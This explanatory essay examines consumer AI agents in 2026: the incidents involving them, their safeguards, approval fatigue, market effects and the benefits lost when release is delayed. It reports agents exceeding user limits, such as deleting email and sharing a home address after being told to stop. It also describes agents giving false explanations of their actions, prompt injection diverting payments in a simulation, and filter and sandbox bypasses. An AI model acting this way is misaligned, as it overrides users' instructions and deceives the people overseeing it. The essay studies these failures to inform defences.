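Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI safety and alignment, reported the best-known accident on X in February 2026. She wrote that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting, and that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using. By her account, the agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation to make room and lost her instruction. Two accounts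 based on what she posted differ on what was deleted. HackerNoobTips, a security site, calls the episode an inbox disaster, whereas Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes files deleted from her Mac.

If her explanation is right, the agent failed because she had set its limit only in the conversation. A program that blocked every deletion until the user clicked to approve it would have kept working however long the conversation became. The accident is therefore stronger evidence against setting limits in the conversation than against hosted agents that enforce them separately.

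Besides the trouble over the price, Muse agreed to sell Robb's keyboard, gave the buyer his home address and sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer arrived late at night, all without Robb's knowledge. He later learned that Muse had shared the address because he had granted an "always allow" permission for Marketplace, where he had entered it as a pickup point. He had assumed that the agent would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer.

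Accounts differ on how far he had authorised this. The Cypriot newspaper Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, relaying the Guardian, reports Robb's claim that he never gave Muse permission to share the address. He had supplied a pickup point and separately approved automatic replies, and Muse later told him that it had wrongly combined the two. He says he then told Muse to stop giving out the address and asked friends to test it, and it gave the address to five more people. The Meta executive David Singleton said that he had contacted Robb, and that in similar reports the company had examined, Muse had followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Meta has confirmed the price error, but the five later disclosures are known only from Robb's account. If they happened, they are the more worrying part, because they mean a user could notice the problem, plainly tell Muse to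 stop, and still not be able to fix it.

The claim that Muse read private messages without permission is less certain. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., was discussing the new iPhone with his podcast co-host in Apple's Messages app when Muse suggested the subject for an article. He said he had never given it access to his messages. When he asked how it knew, Muse answered that the Mac app could see incoming notifications. Aten later found Muse copying a local database of messages and had evidence that it had reached row 187,462, according to *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* (Tom's Hardware).

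Meta denies that this could have happened without his consent. Its spokesman Andy Stone said Muse can read messages only if the user turns on both a Messages connector and Full Disk Access, a setting in Apple's operating system. Singleton added that even a bug in Muse could not bypass those protections and that Muse's explanation about notifications was wrong, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*.

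An independent developer's test supports Meta on the technical point. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) wrote code to read the same database on his own Mac, but the operating system blocked it. When he tried to go through another app that had the necessary access, a warning appeared that Aten would have noticed. Reece is fairly confident that Muse does not read messages without permission, but he could not reconstruct what had happened on Aten's computer. There is therefore evidence of the access itself, but only Aten's claim that it happened without permission. On 2 October, Apple said, without naming a product, that it would add controls to the Mac because agents could reach mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding".

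Both disputes show that an agent's account of its own behaviour is unreliable. When a user asks Muse why it did something, the model writes a plausible answer, which may not match the record of what the software did. Muse's admission to Robb is therefore no better as evidence than its statement to Aten, which Meta says was false. Investigators need logs of what the software did. Meta says Muse gives users a complete audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. This should help them check actions taken through Muse, though it evidently did not settle Aten's case.

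Researchers have also demonstrated flaws that Meta acknowledges. On 21 September, Patrick Wardle, founder of the Objective-See Foundation, which studies Mac security, published a flaw in Muse's Mac app. Malicious software already running on the user's computer could capture the credential that controls the agent. Wardle used a hijacked session to find the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that Meta fixed the app within a day, and that Singleton stressed that an attacker could not exploit the flaw remotely. Wardle confirmed the fix but noted that an attacker could trick a user into running the malicious software.

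Given Singleton's point, the danger is smaller, but it remains. Malicious software on a computer could do harm before Muse existed, but an agent connected to a phone, an inbox and a payment service lets that software reach much more.

Later in September, The Information reported another flaw, which could have let an attacker into the virtual machine that holds a user's emails and files. The user first had to ask Muse to process a link to a hostile page and then choose "allow" on a security notice, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. Meta initially rated the flaw "SEV-2" on its severity scale and later downgraded it to the less serious "SEV-3". It responded by making the warning clearer, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*.

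Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Meta, said on the Big Technology Podcast that it is completely crazy to give an agent access to personal email, bank accounts and password vaults, according to Dir.bg's *Бивш шеф по сигурността на Meta определи AI агента Muse*. An old mailbox may contain passport numbers and years of correspondence with former partners, and some users add a vault with the passwords to their other accounts. He made the same criticism of the startup Instinct. Meta replied that each copy of its agent, Muse, runs on a virtual machine isolated from other people's agents. It also advised users to review what Muse does and to grant only the access they are comfortable with.

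The isolation described in that reply prevents one user's agent from reaching another user's data, but Stamos's main worry is how much a single agent can reach when it is deceived. Meta's advice about access addresses that worry better, although users who follow it give up some of the help that the company advertises.

Some commentators also cite incidents inside the laboratories. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, reports that in August 2026 Meta became the third large developer, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to admit that its agents had gone rogue. Such incidents with test agents show that capable agents can exceed the limits their developers intended, but they do not show how often a consumer product will do so, because the tasks, tools and safeguards differ.

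### What each safeguard can and cannot do

Running an agent on an isolated computer confines the damage it can do. Muse's virtual machine keeps it away from other users' agents, and a faulty program there cannot wipe the user's laptop. An agent like OpenClaw can wipe the laptop if it runs directly on it. The isolation software can itself have flaws. Shortly before launch, Meta's engineers fixed several that could have let the agent out of its virtual machine, according to Punto Informatico's *Muse usciva dalla macchina virtuale prima del lancio*, and the company offers $300,000 to anyone who finds another.

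Isolation also doesn't restrict what the agent does through connected accounts, such as sending emails. Users can weaken isolation themselves by giving the agent access to their computers. Nine days after launching Muse, Meta released the Mac app, which can read local files, messages and notes if the user agrees. The flaw Wardle found was in that app, not in the protections on Meta's own computers. Isolating users from each other doesn't keep Meta from reading their data either, but the company has promised a "Confidential VM" with a key that only the user holds, so that even Meta can't read what is inside.

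Hiding passwords from an agent prevents it from revealing them. According to Columbus's summary of *Security and safety for AI agents*, a post that Meta published with the launch, Muse's credentials are stored outside the part of the machine where the agent runs, and the monitor, Sentinel, inserts the real credential only when a request leaves for the network. A deceived agent therefore cannot email the password to a stranger, but it can still use the account to do harm.

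Amazon disputes that customers' login details are safe with Muse. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse* (2026), Amazon alleged that Muse appears to capture and store them, and Meta answered that it keeps them in encrypted storage that the agent cannot read. Meta therefore agrees that it stores the details but denies that this exposes them.

An agent may also find secrets in the mail it reads, such as the one-time passcodes that many services send by email. Anyone who can read the mailbox may therefore be able to get into other accounts. Meta filters these codes out before they reach Muse, and it paid $90,000 to a researcher who got past the filter with specially formatted text. Meta says it has fixed the weakness.

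When Muse pays through Link, a service of the payments company Stripe, Link generates a card number that works only once, so a dishonest shop cannot charge it again. This does not stop the agent from buying the wrong thing. Link's protections include free coverage for damaged or lost items and returns on eligible purchases. Returns would help with an unwanted pair of shoes, but perhaps not with a flight for the wrong week.

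Narrow permissions reduce the harm an agent can do, whether it misunderstands its user or is attacked. An agent without permission to send mail, for example, cannot send the wrong message in either case. Axios reports that Muse's users can limit access to one task, service, transaction or period of time. O'Reilly advises in 404 Media that an agent should not be able to change something it only needs to read.

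People grant permissions before they know what the agent will do with them. Robb's choice of "always allow" looked like permission to answer buyers but turned out to cover his address. Changing permissions later is also a weak remedy. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a credit card can take in the entire transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has already seen. Turning off memory sharing between OpenAI's dots and ChatGPT, for example, does not automatically delete what the agent has already received.

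A monitor such as Sentinel can enforce a limit that the model has lost track of. In Yue's case, a monitor that required approval for deletions would have stopped the agent. But a monitor can check an action only against the permissions and warning signs it has. If the user has allowed Muse to answer buyers, a message containing a pickup address may look ordinary. Monitors that estimate danger also make errors. Anthropic writes that any probabilistic defence has a "non-zero miss rate", and it puts most of its engineering effort into restricting what agents can do. It adds that many of its most surprising security failures have occurred in those restrictions.

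A ban on certain actions is the simplest safeguard. Neither an attacker nor a tired user can make Claude Duet trade securities, for example, because the user's approval does not lift the ban. This makes the agent less convenient to use. A ban also covers only the actions someone thought to list. An agent that may not transfer money may still be able to email an accountant and ask her to do it, so a ban works best when the user must also approve outgoing messages.

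### Why people approve without reading

Approval requests are supposed to catch what the other safeguards miss. They work well when the user can check the request. Anthropic's *Claude Duet* shows the agent asking a café owner to approve $640 for a county health permit, with the amount and purpose on the screen. In another example, the agent drafts an email to an investor and asks, "Send from you?" The owner knows whether she needs a permit and who the investor is. She would find it much harder to judge a request to let the agent connect to an unfamiliar web address.

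Frequent requests undermine this protection. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. Most requests are probably harmless, so the 93% alone does not prove carelessness. But if an agent makes 20 requests a day and one in a thousand is harmful, its user will see a harmful one about every 50 days, after approving some 1,000 harmless ones. Reading each request takes a few seconds and almost never changes the answer, so people stop reading.

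Meta's executives gave the same reason for limiting Muse's requests, telling Axios that people who must approve every small action may start to approve by reflex. Muse therefore asks before more sensitive actions but proceeds with lower-risk tasks if the user has authorised them before. Anthropic has likewise given Claude Code, its agent for programmers, an "auto mode" that approves safer actions without asking.

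An invented example shows when it helps to ask the user only about sensitive actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 100 look sensitive and 900 look routine. Ten are wrong, eight of them sensitive and two routine. If the agent asks about every action, the weary user catches only 20% of the errors, so eight get through. If it asks only about the 100 sensitive actions, she reads more carefully and catches 75% of the errors among them. She blocks six of those eight, so four errors get through, two sensitive and two routine.

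Suppose the sorting is poor, and eight of the ten errors are among the actions that look routine. Asking only about the actions that look sensitive catches 1.5 errors on average and lets 8.5 through, which is slightly worse than asking about everything. Fewer requests make users safer only if the developer knows which actions are dangerous. Robb's address went out under a standing permission, which suggests that a message to a buyer can be routine or sensitive depending on what it contains.

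Developers can also reduce the number of approval requests without giving the agent more freedom. NVIDIA, writing about agents for programmers, recommends short lists of network addresses that an agent may contact, because deciding many cases in advance reduces approval fatigue. The user still has to decide about anything outside the list, but these requests are rare enough that she notices them.

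Meta responded to the flaw that required a click on "allow" by making its warnings clearer, which is a weaker remedy. Clearer warnings help users who read the notice but have trouble understanding it. For users who have learned to press "allow" without looking, the developer would do better to block the action or require a step they can't complete by habit, such as typing the recipient's name.

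## What could widespread use do to other people, markets and users' choices?

Permissions, monitors and approval requests mostly protect the person who uses an agent. That person may have no reason to object when the agent reads a friend's secrets or takes the last table at a restaurant. Some effects appear only when thousands of agents act at once, so a test of one agent with one user would miss them. People have already experienced a few of these effects, researchers have seen others only in simulated markets, and the rest are predictions.

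### People who never chose an agent

When someone connects their inbox to an AI agent, the agent can read messages from other people who never agreed to this. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who represents survivors of stalking and sexual exploitation, raises this objection to Muse in the Los Angeles Times. Her examples are texts about an abusive relationship, an intimate photograph sent to a partner and secrets in an email to a friend. The sender agreed to share each of these with one person, but not with an AI company. Goldberg argues that privacy rules generally consider only the person who agrees to share information and neglect everyone else in the conversation.

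Goldberg's objection is strong against an agent that searches a whole archive and remembers what it finds, but weaker against one that reads only new messages from the dentist. One reply to the objection is that senders have never controlled what happens to their messages, since the recipient can forward an email and the company that runs her mailbox already stores it. But forwarding shares one message, whereas connecting an inbox may share twenty years of them. An agent can also find every mention of a friend's illness in seconds and keep a note of it in memory.

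Agents may also reach messages that even their users did not mean to share. One Meta employee reported that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she had not knowingly connected. Reuters then ran tests with Signal and the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Shivam's *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy* reports that Muse took the text of Signal messages from notifications on Android phones, and that on a Mac it opened Signal and captured the screen. In both cases it used permissions that the user had granted during setup. iPhones blocked Muse's attempts to do the same. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*, testers had asked Muse to read the messages, so the tests do not show how often it would do so without being asked.

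Encryption protects a message in transit, but the recipient's phone has to decrypt it to display it, so the sister's privacy depended on the settings of someone else's phone. Signal has since restricted AI assistants' access to its app, and its president, Meredith Whittaker, wants all developers to be able to block agents from their apps. Meta replied that Muse can use only permissions that users have explicitly granted. That addresses the charge that Muse broke in, but it does not protect the sister, who had not given any permission.

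It is less clear whether information has passed from one user's agent to another's. UA.News' *Meta employees report possible Muse access to Signal chats* describes an employee whose agent offered to write to a seller about collecting a coffee table, then said it had probably drawn on somebody else's conversation. Another employee was discussing fishing when Muse gave him what it presented as the balances of two bank accounts. Reuters could not determine whether the balances were real. Meta attributes many such reports to hallucination, in which a model invents false but plausible details, and says it has fixed the problem. The agent's explanation of the coffee table offer does not settle the matter, because an agent's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence.

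Goldberg also expects stalkers and abusers to look for ways to exploit AI. The cases she cites involve other technologies, so for personal agents this is a prediction. In one case, police officers improperly tracked former partners through Flock, a network of cameras that read licence plates. With a personal agent, an abuser who knows his partner's passcode could ask where she will be on Thursday and whether she has written to a lawyer. He could already search her phone himself, but that takes longer and she might catch him.

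Meta's main safeguards would do little to stop him. Isolation keeps out other people's agents, but he is using hers, and approval requests would go to whoever is holding the phone. The "Confidential VM" that Meta has promised would partly answer Goldberg's complaint about AI companies, since even Meta could not read the mail inside it, but it might also make abuse harder for Meta to detect. Non-users would benefit more from an agent that refused to compile a record of someone's movements, or that alerted all of the owner's devices when a new person began giving it instructions.

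### When asking costs nothing

Many online services rely on requests taking effort to make. A diner seeking a table at a popular restaurant checks the booking site a few times and then gives up. In September 2026, a venture capitalist asked Instinct to find him a table at a sought-after Manhattan steakhouse on the booking platform Resy. The Israeli news site ynet reports that the agent sent about 200 requests an hour and checked every 0.4 seconds when new tables were due to appear. Resy blocked his account, which he discovered only when he tried to book a dinner. Resy later restored the account.

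An agent that checks a site every 0.4 seconds makes 150 requests a minute. If 10,000 people had agents checking for the same table at that rate, the site would receive 25,000 requests a second, though only one person could get the table. That scenario is hypothetical, but Resy has already had trouble with individual accounts. Instinct was open only by invitation at the time, so limiting the number of users did not protect Resy from a single user's agent. Capping how often each agent could query a site would have done more.

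People were using bots to book restaurant tables long before Muse. In January 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Reservation scalpers are headed for Philly. Can restaurants clap back?* described people who used bots and other means to take free reservations and resell them. Tables at the most exclusive restaurants sold for $350 to $1,700 on one resale site, and a student told the New Yorker that he had made $70,000 from reselling reservations. Personal agents are therefore not to blame for the whole problem. They give ordinary diners a tool that mainly resellers used before, which might reduce the resellers' advantage.

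When people use agents to compete for something scarce, such as a restaurant table, the benefit to each person shrinks as more people use them. A reporter in The Indian Express' *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks* asked Muse and OpenAI's dots to find a table at Sun Moon Studio, a 12-seat restaurant in Oakland where he had never managed to book. Both failed repeatedly before dots reached the confirmation page for a table in late November, which somebody else would otherwise have had. If everyone who wanted a table used an agent, each person would be roughly as likely to get one as before, and the booking site would have far more traffic to handle. The same would apply to concert tickets and limited-edition trainers. A lottery that each person could enter only once would remove the advantage of speed.

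Automated booking can also leave restaurants with empty seats. Restaurateurs told ynet that some automated reservations were later cancelled or gave the wrong number of guests, such as a booking for five when only two people came. Hindustan Times reports that Instinct has won over some booking companies by agreeing to stop its agents from making many reservations and cancelling all but one. The developer of an open-source agent could not make that promise, because users can remove the rule.

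Some restaurants have responded by relying more on the telephone. In Infostart's *Máris kiborították a randalírozó AI-ügynökök az éttermeseket* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, the London restaurateur Jeremy King says customers will find it much easier to get a table by phoning. Relying on the phone could be worse for people who have never used an agent, such as a deaf customer who relied on online booking. It may not keep agents out either. Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, answers the booking line himself and recently took a call from a realistic voice that admitted to being an AI when he asked. Hindustan Times reports that many American businesses hung up on Muse's calls, which is why Meta tested human callers.

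Agents also make it harder for a business to tell its customers from criminals. Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer, was trying out Instinct in October 2026 when more than 20 new listings appeared on his eBay account in quick succession. eBay concluded that someone had hacked the account, removed the listings and reset his password, according to Gazetteer SF's *The internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026). If many honest customers use agents that behave like hackers, eBay must either lock out more of those customers or relax its checks and let more real hackers through. Agents would ease this problem by identifying themselves, but Amazon complained that Muse did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta’s viral AI agent can now book travel and shop for you* (2026).

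Making messages easier to write similarly shifts work to the people who read them. A senior manager at a New York restaurant group told ynet that she thinks chatbots write about half of the complaints she receives. One diner in Brooklyn ate everything, left a 20% tip and five minutes later sent an AI-written email demanding a full refund. Those customers still had to ask for each letter. An agent with access to its user's receipts could draft one after every meal without being asked, though this is conjecture. Restaurants have begun to answer with AI too, which saves them time but makes managers less likely to notice a serious complaint.

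### A simulated market

Incidents like these show what one or two agents did, but not how a market would work if most buyers and sellers used agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Microsoft, studied this in a simulated market. In the larger version, 100 agents shopped for invented customers among 300 invented businesses, each with its own agent. The customers wanted either Mexican food or building work. For example, a customer might want flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent had to search for restaurants, message them about prices and amenities, compare their offers and pay.

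The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the requested items. If those items cost $20 on average, a suitable meal for $18 scores 40 − 18 = 22. A $15 meal at a restaurant without the live music she asked for scores −15, because the fit is 0 and she has still paid $15.

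With a realistic search tool, the better commercial models did better than choosing at random among restaurants that served the right dishes, and better than choosing the cheapest of them, which might lack the right amenities. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches to start with, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. This supports the idea that agents can save people money and trouble by asking questions that a person would not bother to ask.

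When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to talk to more unsuitable businesses, whose offers then arrived early.

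Agents accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepted the third. The lowest rate was GPT-4.1's when hiring contractors, and even then it accepted the third proposal only 13.3% of the time. If real agents behaved like this, a restaurant with instant automated replies would beat a better one whose owner answers messages later. Businesses would then have a reason to spend money on replying faster instead of on improving what they sell.

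A developer could probably reduce this bias with ordinary software that collects several offers before the model sees any of them. Dishonest sellers may be harder to deal with. The researchers let some businesses add fake awards, invented reviews or false warnings about competitors to their descriptions, and others tried prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, prompt injection often diverted all the payments to the dishonest business. Fake awards and reviews also misled the smaller models.

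These results come from a simulation with models from 2025. The simulated customers never came back, so a restaurant that lied about its awards did not lose their trust. In a real market, bad reviews and refunds would punish some of this dishonesty, but sellers could also keep adjusting their tactics as they learned what worked.

### When many people share one shopper

People make different mistakes when they shop, and many of those mistakes cancel out across a market. Agents that use the same model may all make the same mistake. Suppose a million people each use an agent that has a 1% chance of ordering the wrong item. If the errors are independent, there will be about 10,000 wrong orders, spread across many shops and days. If one misleading listing would fool every agent, and it has a 1% chance of appearing, there will most likely be no wrong orders, but there could be a million at once.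 The average is the same in both cases, but a shop could cope with its share of the 10,000 and not with a million.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' shopping habits have in common. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and asked agents to choose a good one for a typical person. For each type of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, they made 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products' positions and randomly varying their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. This let them separate the effect of each feature from the quality of the product.

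When AI agents did the shopping, some brands of stapler never sold. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. A manufacturer's sales could therefore depend on which company's agent is popular that year. An update to an agent's model could also shift sales. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row, and sales shifted even though the products had not changed.

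The researchers used a standard model of choice in which each feature multiplies the odds that the agent picks a product. For GPT-4.1, the label "Overall Pick", which a shop gives to products it recommends, multiplied the odds by about 2.2. If the agent would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9), the label raises that to about 20%. The table shows how different changes affected such a product.

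| Change to a product that the agent chooses 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

With GPT-4.1, a seller whose product had the "Overall Pick" label could charge 65% more without losing sales. For GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top made up for roughly doubling its price. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Replacing the web page with a plain list of product data also made little difference, so the bias did not come from how the page looked.

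Sellers can take advantage of these habits. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing any features. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but some of the others produced very large gains. A phone cover, for example, gained 23.6 percentage points of market share when Gemini was the buyer. If every seller did the same, the gains might cancel out, and the descriptions would suit machines better than people.

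Like the agents, people favour the top of the page and trust a shop's recommendations, and the agents' sensitivity to price was similar to published estimates for human shoppers. The experiment therefore does not show that agents shop worse than people. The agents also had no information about the customer. Personal agents that knew their users' hand sizes and colour preferences would not all pick the same phone cover. This should reduce the concentration of sales, but some bias towards the top of the page remained even when the researchers told the agents to ignore position and put price first.

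### Cheaper search and stronger bargaining

The most plausible benefit to consumers is easier comparison shopping. Many people renew their home insurance without checking other prices because they don't expect to save enough to justify an afternoon of phone calls. Muse can compare insurers, negotiate with the current one and wait on hold, according to The Week. An agent that finds a better price helps its user even if it chooses the second-best insurer out of ten.

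The effects on everyone else are conjecture, and they could be good or bad. An insurer that expects most customers to shop around may lower its prices for all of them, including those without agents. Or it may offer discounts only to customers whose agents ask, and recover the money from customers who never ask. Waiting on hold discourages some callers, which shortens the queue for the rest. It wouldn't discourage agents, so people who phone for themselves might wait longer.

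Bargaining power also depends on the agent's skill. A careless agent can weaken its user's position, as Muse did when it offered a buyer a price $100 below Matt Robb's minimum. Companies can use agents too, and an insurer that negotiates thousands of times a day has more chances than any customer to learn what works.

Agents could also free people from some advertising. All three models in the shopping experiment were less likely to buy a product with a "Sponsored" label. Shoppers may welcome this, but Amazon earns much of its profit from adverts, and Hindustan Times suggests Amazon has little need for the extra traffic agents might bring. A shop that loses advertising income will look for other revenue. It could, for example, charge sellers for the "Overall Pick" label, and agents would then have less reason to trust the label.

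### Reliance and lost practice

Instinct says about half of the people who sign up still use it at least once a week after the first month, and about 40% connect a credit card within three weeks. These figures show that users come to trust the agent, but they don't show harmful dependence, because people also use harmless products, such as washing machines, every week.

There is better evidence that AI models agree with their users too readily, which is a related problem. Researchers at Stanford University tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceitful or illegal behaviour, according to Hindustan Times. The study concerned chatbots, but personal agents are built on similar models. If a chatbot wrongly takes its user's side in a quarrel, it gives her bad advice, but an agent could also act on that advice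 by drafting an angry email or cancelling a dinner.

Myra Cheng, the study's lead author, worries that people "will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations". A test of models' answers cannot confirm this. How much a lost skill matters depends on the task. Losing the habit of comparing broadband prices matters very little, but someone who lets an agent handle every awkward conversation with her landlord may find the next one harder to handle herself.

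Lost practice could also make approval requests less effective. A person who has booked her own flights for years knows that 40 minutes is too short to change planes at a large airport. After three years of approving her agent's bookings, she might not notice such a short connection. This too is conjecture, but developers could test it by occasionally showing long-term users a flawed plan.

An agent can influence its user without arguing for anything. It decides when to mention that her running shoes are wearing out and which three hotels to show her. Although she can reject any suggestion, she cannot consider a hotel that the agent left out. It also knows far more about her than a shop assistant would, including what she earns and which purchases she has regretted. It is not yet clear whether agents will change what people want or just save them the trouble of looking.

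### An assistant that earns from purchases

Influence of this kind matters more if the agent's developer makes money from what the user buys. Mark Zuckerberg expects Muse to make money through subscriptions and a cut of the transactions it handles, according to Hindustan Times. The Week describes the cut as a small fee on everything people buy through Muse, which does not show adverts. Meta's stated plan therefore includes a conflict of interest, though whether Muse would ever favour Meta over its user is conjecture.

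How much Meta is tempted to steer users toward more expensive options depends on how it sets its fee. Suppose it takes 2% of every purchase, and an agent can book either of two equally good hotels, at $200 or $260. Meta earns $4 from the first and $5.20 from the second. Choosing the second would earn Meta an extra $1.20 and cost the user $60, which is a poor trade if she might notice and leave, but over a million such bookings Meta would gain $1.2 million.

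Fees that differ between sellers create a stronger temptation to steer users. If two hotels both cost $200, Meta earns $2 from one that pays it 1% and $10 from one that pays it 5%. The user pays the same either way, so she has no reason to complain even if the second hotel is slightly worse. Any percentage fee also gives Meta a reason to want users to buy something. Meta would earn nothing when Muse advised someone to keep her old phone, and less when Muse negotiated a lower price.

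Bias could arise without anyone at Meta intending it. Meta has made arrangements with Walmart, Expedia, Sainsbury's, easyJet and others so that Muse can deal with them more easily. With other companies, Muse has to use the ordinary website, which may well be slower. If Muse had the preference for early offers that Bansal and colleagues found, Meta's partners would win more sales just because their answers arrived first. Developers could also introduce a bias by training the agent to complete more purchases, because it is easier to measure whether a purchase was completed than whether it was wise.

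Conflicts like this existed before AI assistants. Travel agents have long earned commission, and search engines sell the places at the top of the page. But a shopper using a search engine can still see the other results and can usually tell which ones are adverts, whereas an AI assistant may show her only the finished booking.

Competition offers some protection, because a rival could advertise an agent that takes no commission. But users would have to be able to compare the two, and a person whose agent has spent years learning her preferences may be reluctant to switch. Showing the fee and the rejected options beside each purchase would help more directly. Allouah and colleagues propose that developers or independent evaluators publish profiles of how each agent responds to prices, positions and labels. Meta could let outsiders test the effect of its fees in the same way, by randomly changing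 which sellers pay a commission and checking whether Muse's choices change.

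## What do people lose while a release is delayed?

Delaying an assistant's release delays its help as well as its harms. Defenders of early release argue that if an assistant is useful on balance, people lose something every month they go without it, and those who cannot afford human help lose the most. A rich family can already pay an accountant to do its taxes and a personal assistant to argue with its insurer, while a single parent on a low wage does both herself in the evening or leaves them undone.

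### Who stands to gain

OpenAI, which sells such assistants, asked people in the United States how much they would have paid in 2025 for a digital assistant's help with everyday activities (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, *LifeVal*, 2026). Scaled up to the whole country, the answers come to about $1.7 trillion a year. Household activities, which include managing money and arranging repairs, account for $505 billion of this, and caring for and helping others for $329 billion. Telephone calls come to $64 billion, and government services and civic duties to $46 billion.

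Dividing the total by twelve would give a cost of about $145 billion for each month of delay, which is far too high for any real product. Respondents had to imagine an assistant that knew their preferences perfectly and never made a mistake. They also valued each activity separately, so they never had to say whether they would pay for all of them together. The sum is about $6,360 a year per person, whereas Muse's most expensive plan costs $1,200. Yang and colleagues also excluded 2,011 of the 3,837 respondents for failing at least one of five comprehension and attention checks, and the rest may not be typical.

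The survey may understate the benefit to people with little money, who cannot offer much for an hour's help even when they need it badly. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that eligible households miss out on social benefits partly because of paperwork and the effort of learning the rules. Many low-income households also pay for help with their tax returns to claim benefits administered through the tax system. An agent that filled in these forms correctly would save that fee and could bring in money the family would otherwise never have claimed.

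An AI agent can save people the trouble of phoning their insurer. Eli Tan, a New York Times reporter, used Muse for two weeks and had it call his dental insurer. According to The Week, it gave his member ID, answered a security question, waited on hold and connected him to a representative. Without that help, a person who cannot sit on hold during working hours might never make a claim.

An agent can handle some of the administration around care, though it can't wash or lift an elderly relative. The reviewer in Mint's *I tried Meta's Muse AI agent* gave Muse four dates and her preferred babysitters, logged in to a complicated childcare site herself, and made lunch while Muse made the bookings. An agent could also help disabled people by phoning a business for a deaf customer, or by letting someone who finds typing painful complete a long form with one dictated instruction. These last two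 examples are inferred from what the products can do, and in practice many American businesses have hung up on Muse's calls.

Small businesses could gain in a similar way, because a café owner without a bookkeeper handles permits and invoices herself. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2026 that nine million small businesses used at least one of Meta's AI creative tools, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. Those tools are for advertising, however, and the figure doesn't show whether the businesses benefited.

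### How strong is the evidence?

The best evidence would be a trial that gave an agent to randomly chosen people and compared their time and results with those of people without one. No such trial of Muse, dots, Duet or any similar consumer agent appears to have been published.

Researchers have run such trials at work. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), half the participants could use an agent's suggestions while doing four tasks in Microsoft Entra, a system that controls who can log in to a company's computers. The researchers measured accuracy as well as time, because people without the agent might quickly give up on a task they found too hard. A trial of consumer agents would need the same precaution. If it measured only time, someone who gave up on a benefits form after five minutes and got no benefits would seem to have done better than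 someone who completed it with an agent in fifteen.

Studies of consumer tasks have not measured what people lose by not having an agent. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people tried two agents, Operator and Manus, in 20-minute sessions, but nobody did the tasks without an agent for comparison. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 248 people used an agent as a daily assistant for jobs such as booking flights. The experiment examined trust and how well the person and the agent performed together.

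*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by the startup Wajo AI of its own assistant, Fo, in a simulated world of invented businesses. The errands included setbacks, such as a vendor who never replies. Fo completed 71% of them. OpenClaw, which had fewer tools, completed 42% of the errands given to both agents. Even in tasks where the user would always have said yes, Fo needed about four replies from the user for every ten runs. The company was testing its own product on deliberately difficult errands, and the results do not include minutes saved, but they suggest that any estimate of time saved should allow for unfinished errands and interruptions.

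*LifeVal* also tested OpenAI's models on 169 tasks from people's lives. When a requirement depended on something the user had mentioned only in a past conversation, the models met it a third of the time. An assistant that forgets which school a user's child attends saves that user less time than the perfect assistant imagined in the survey.

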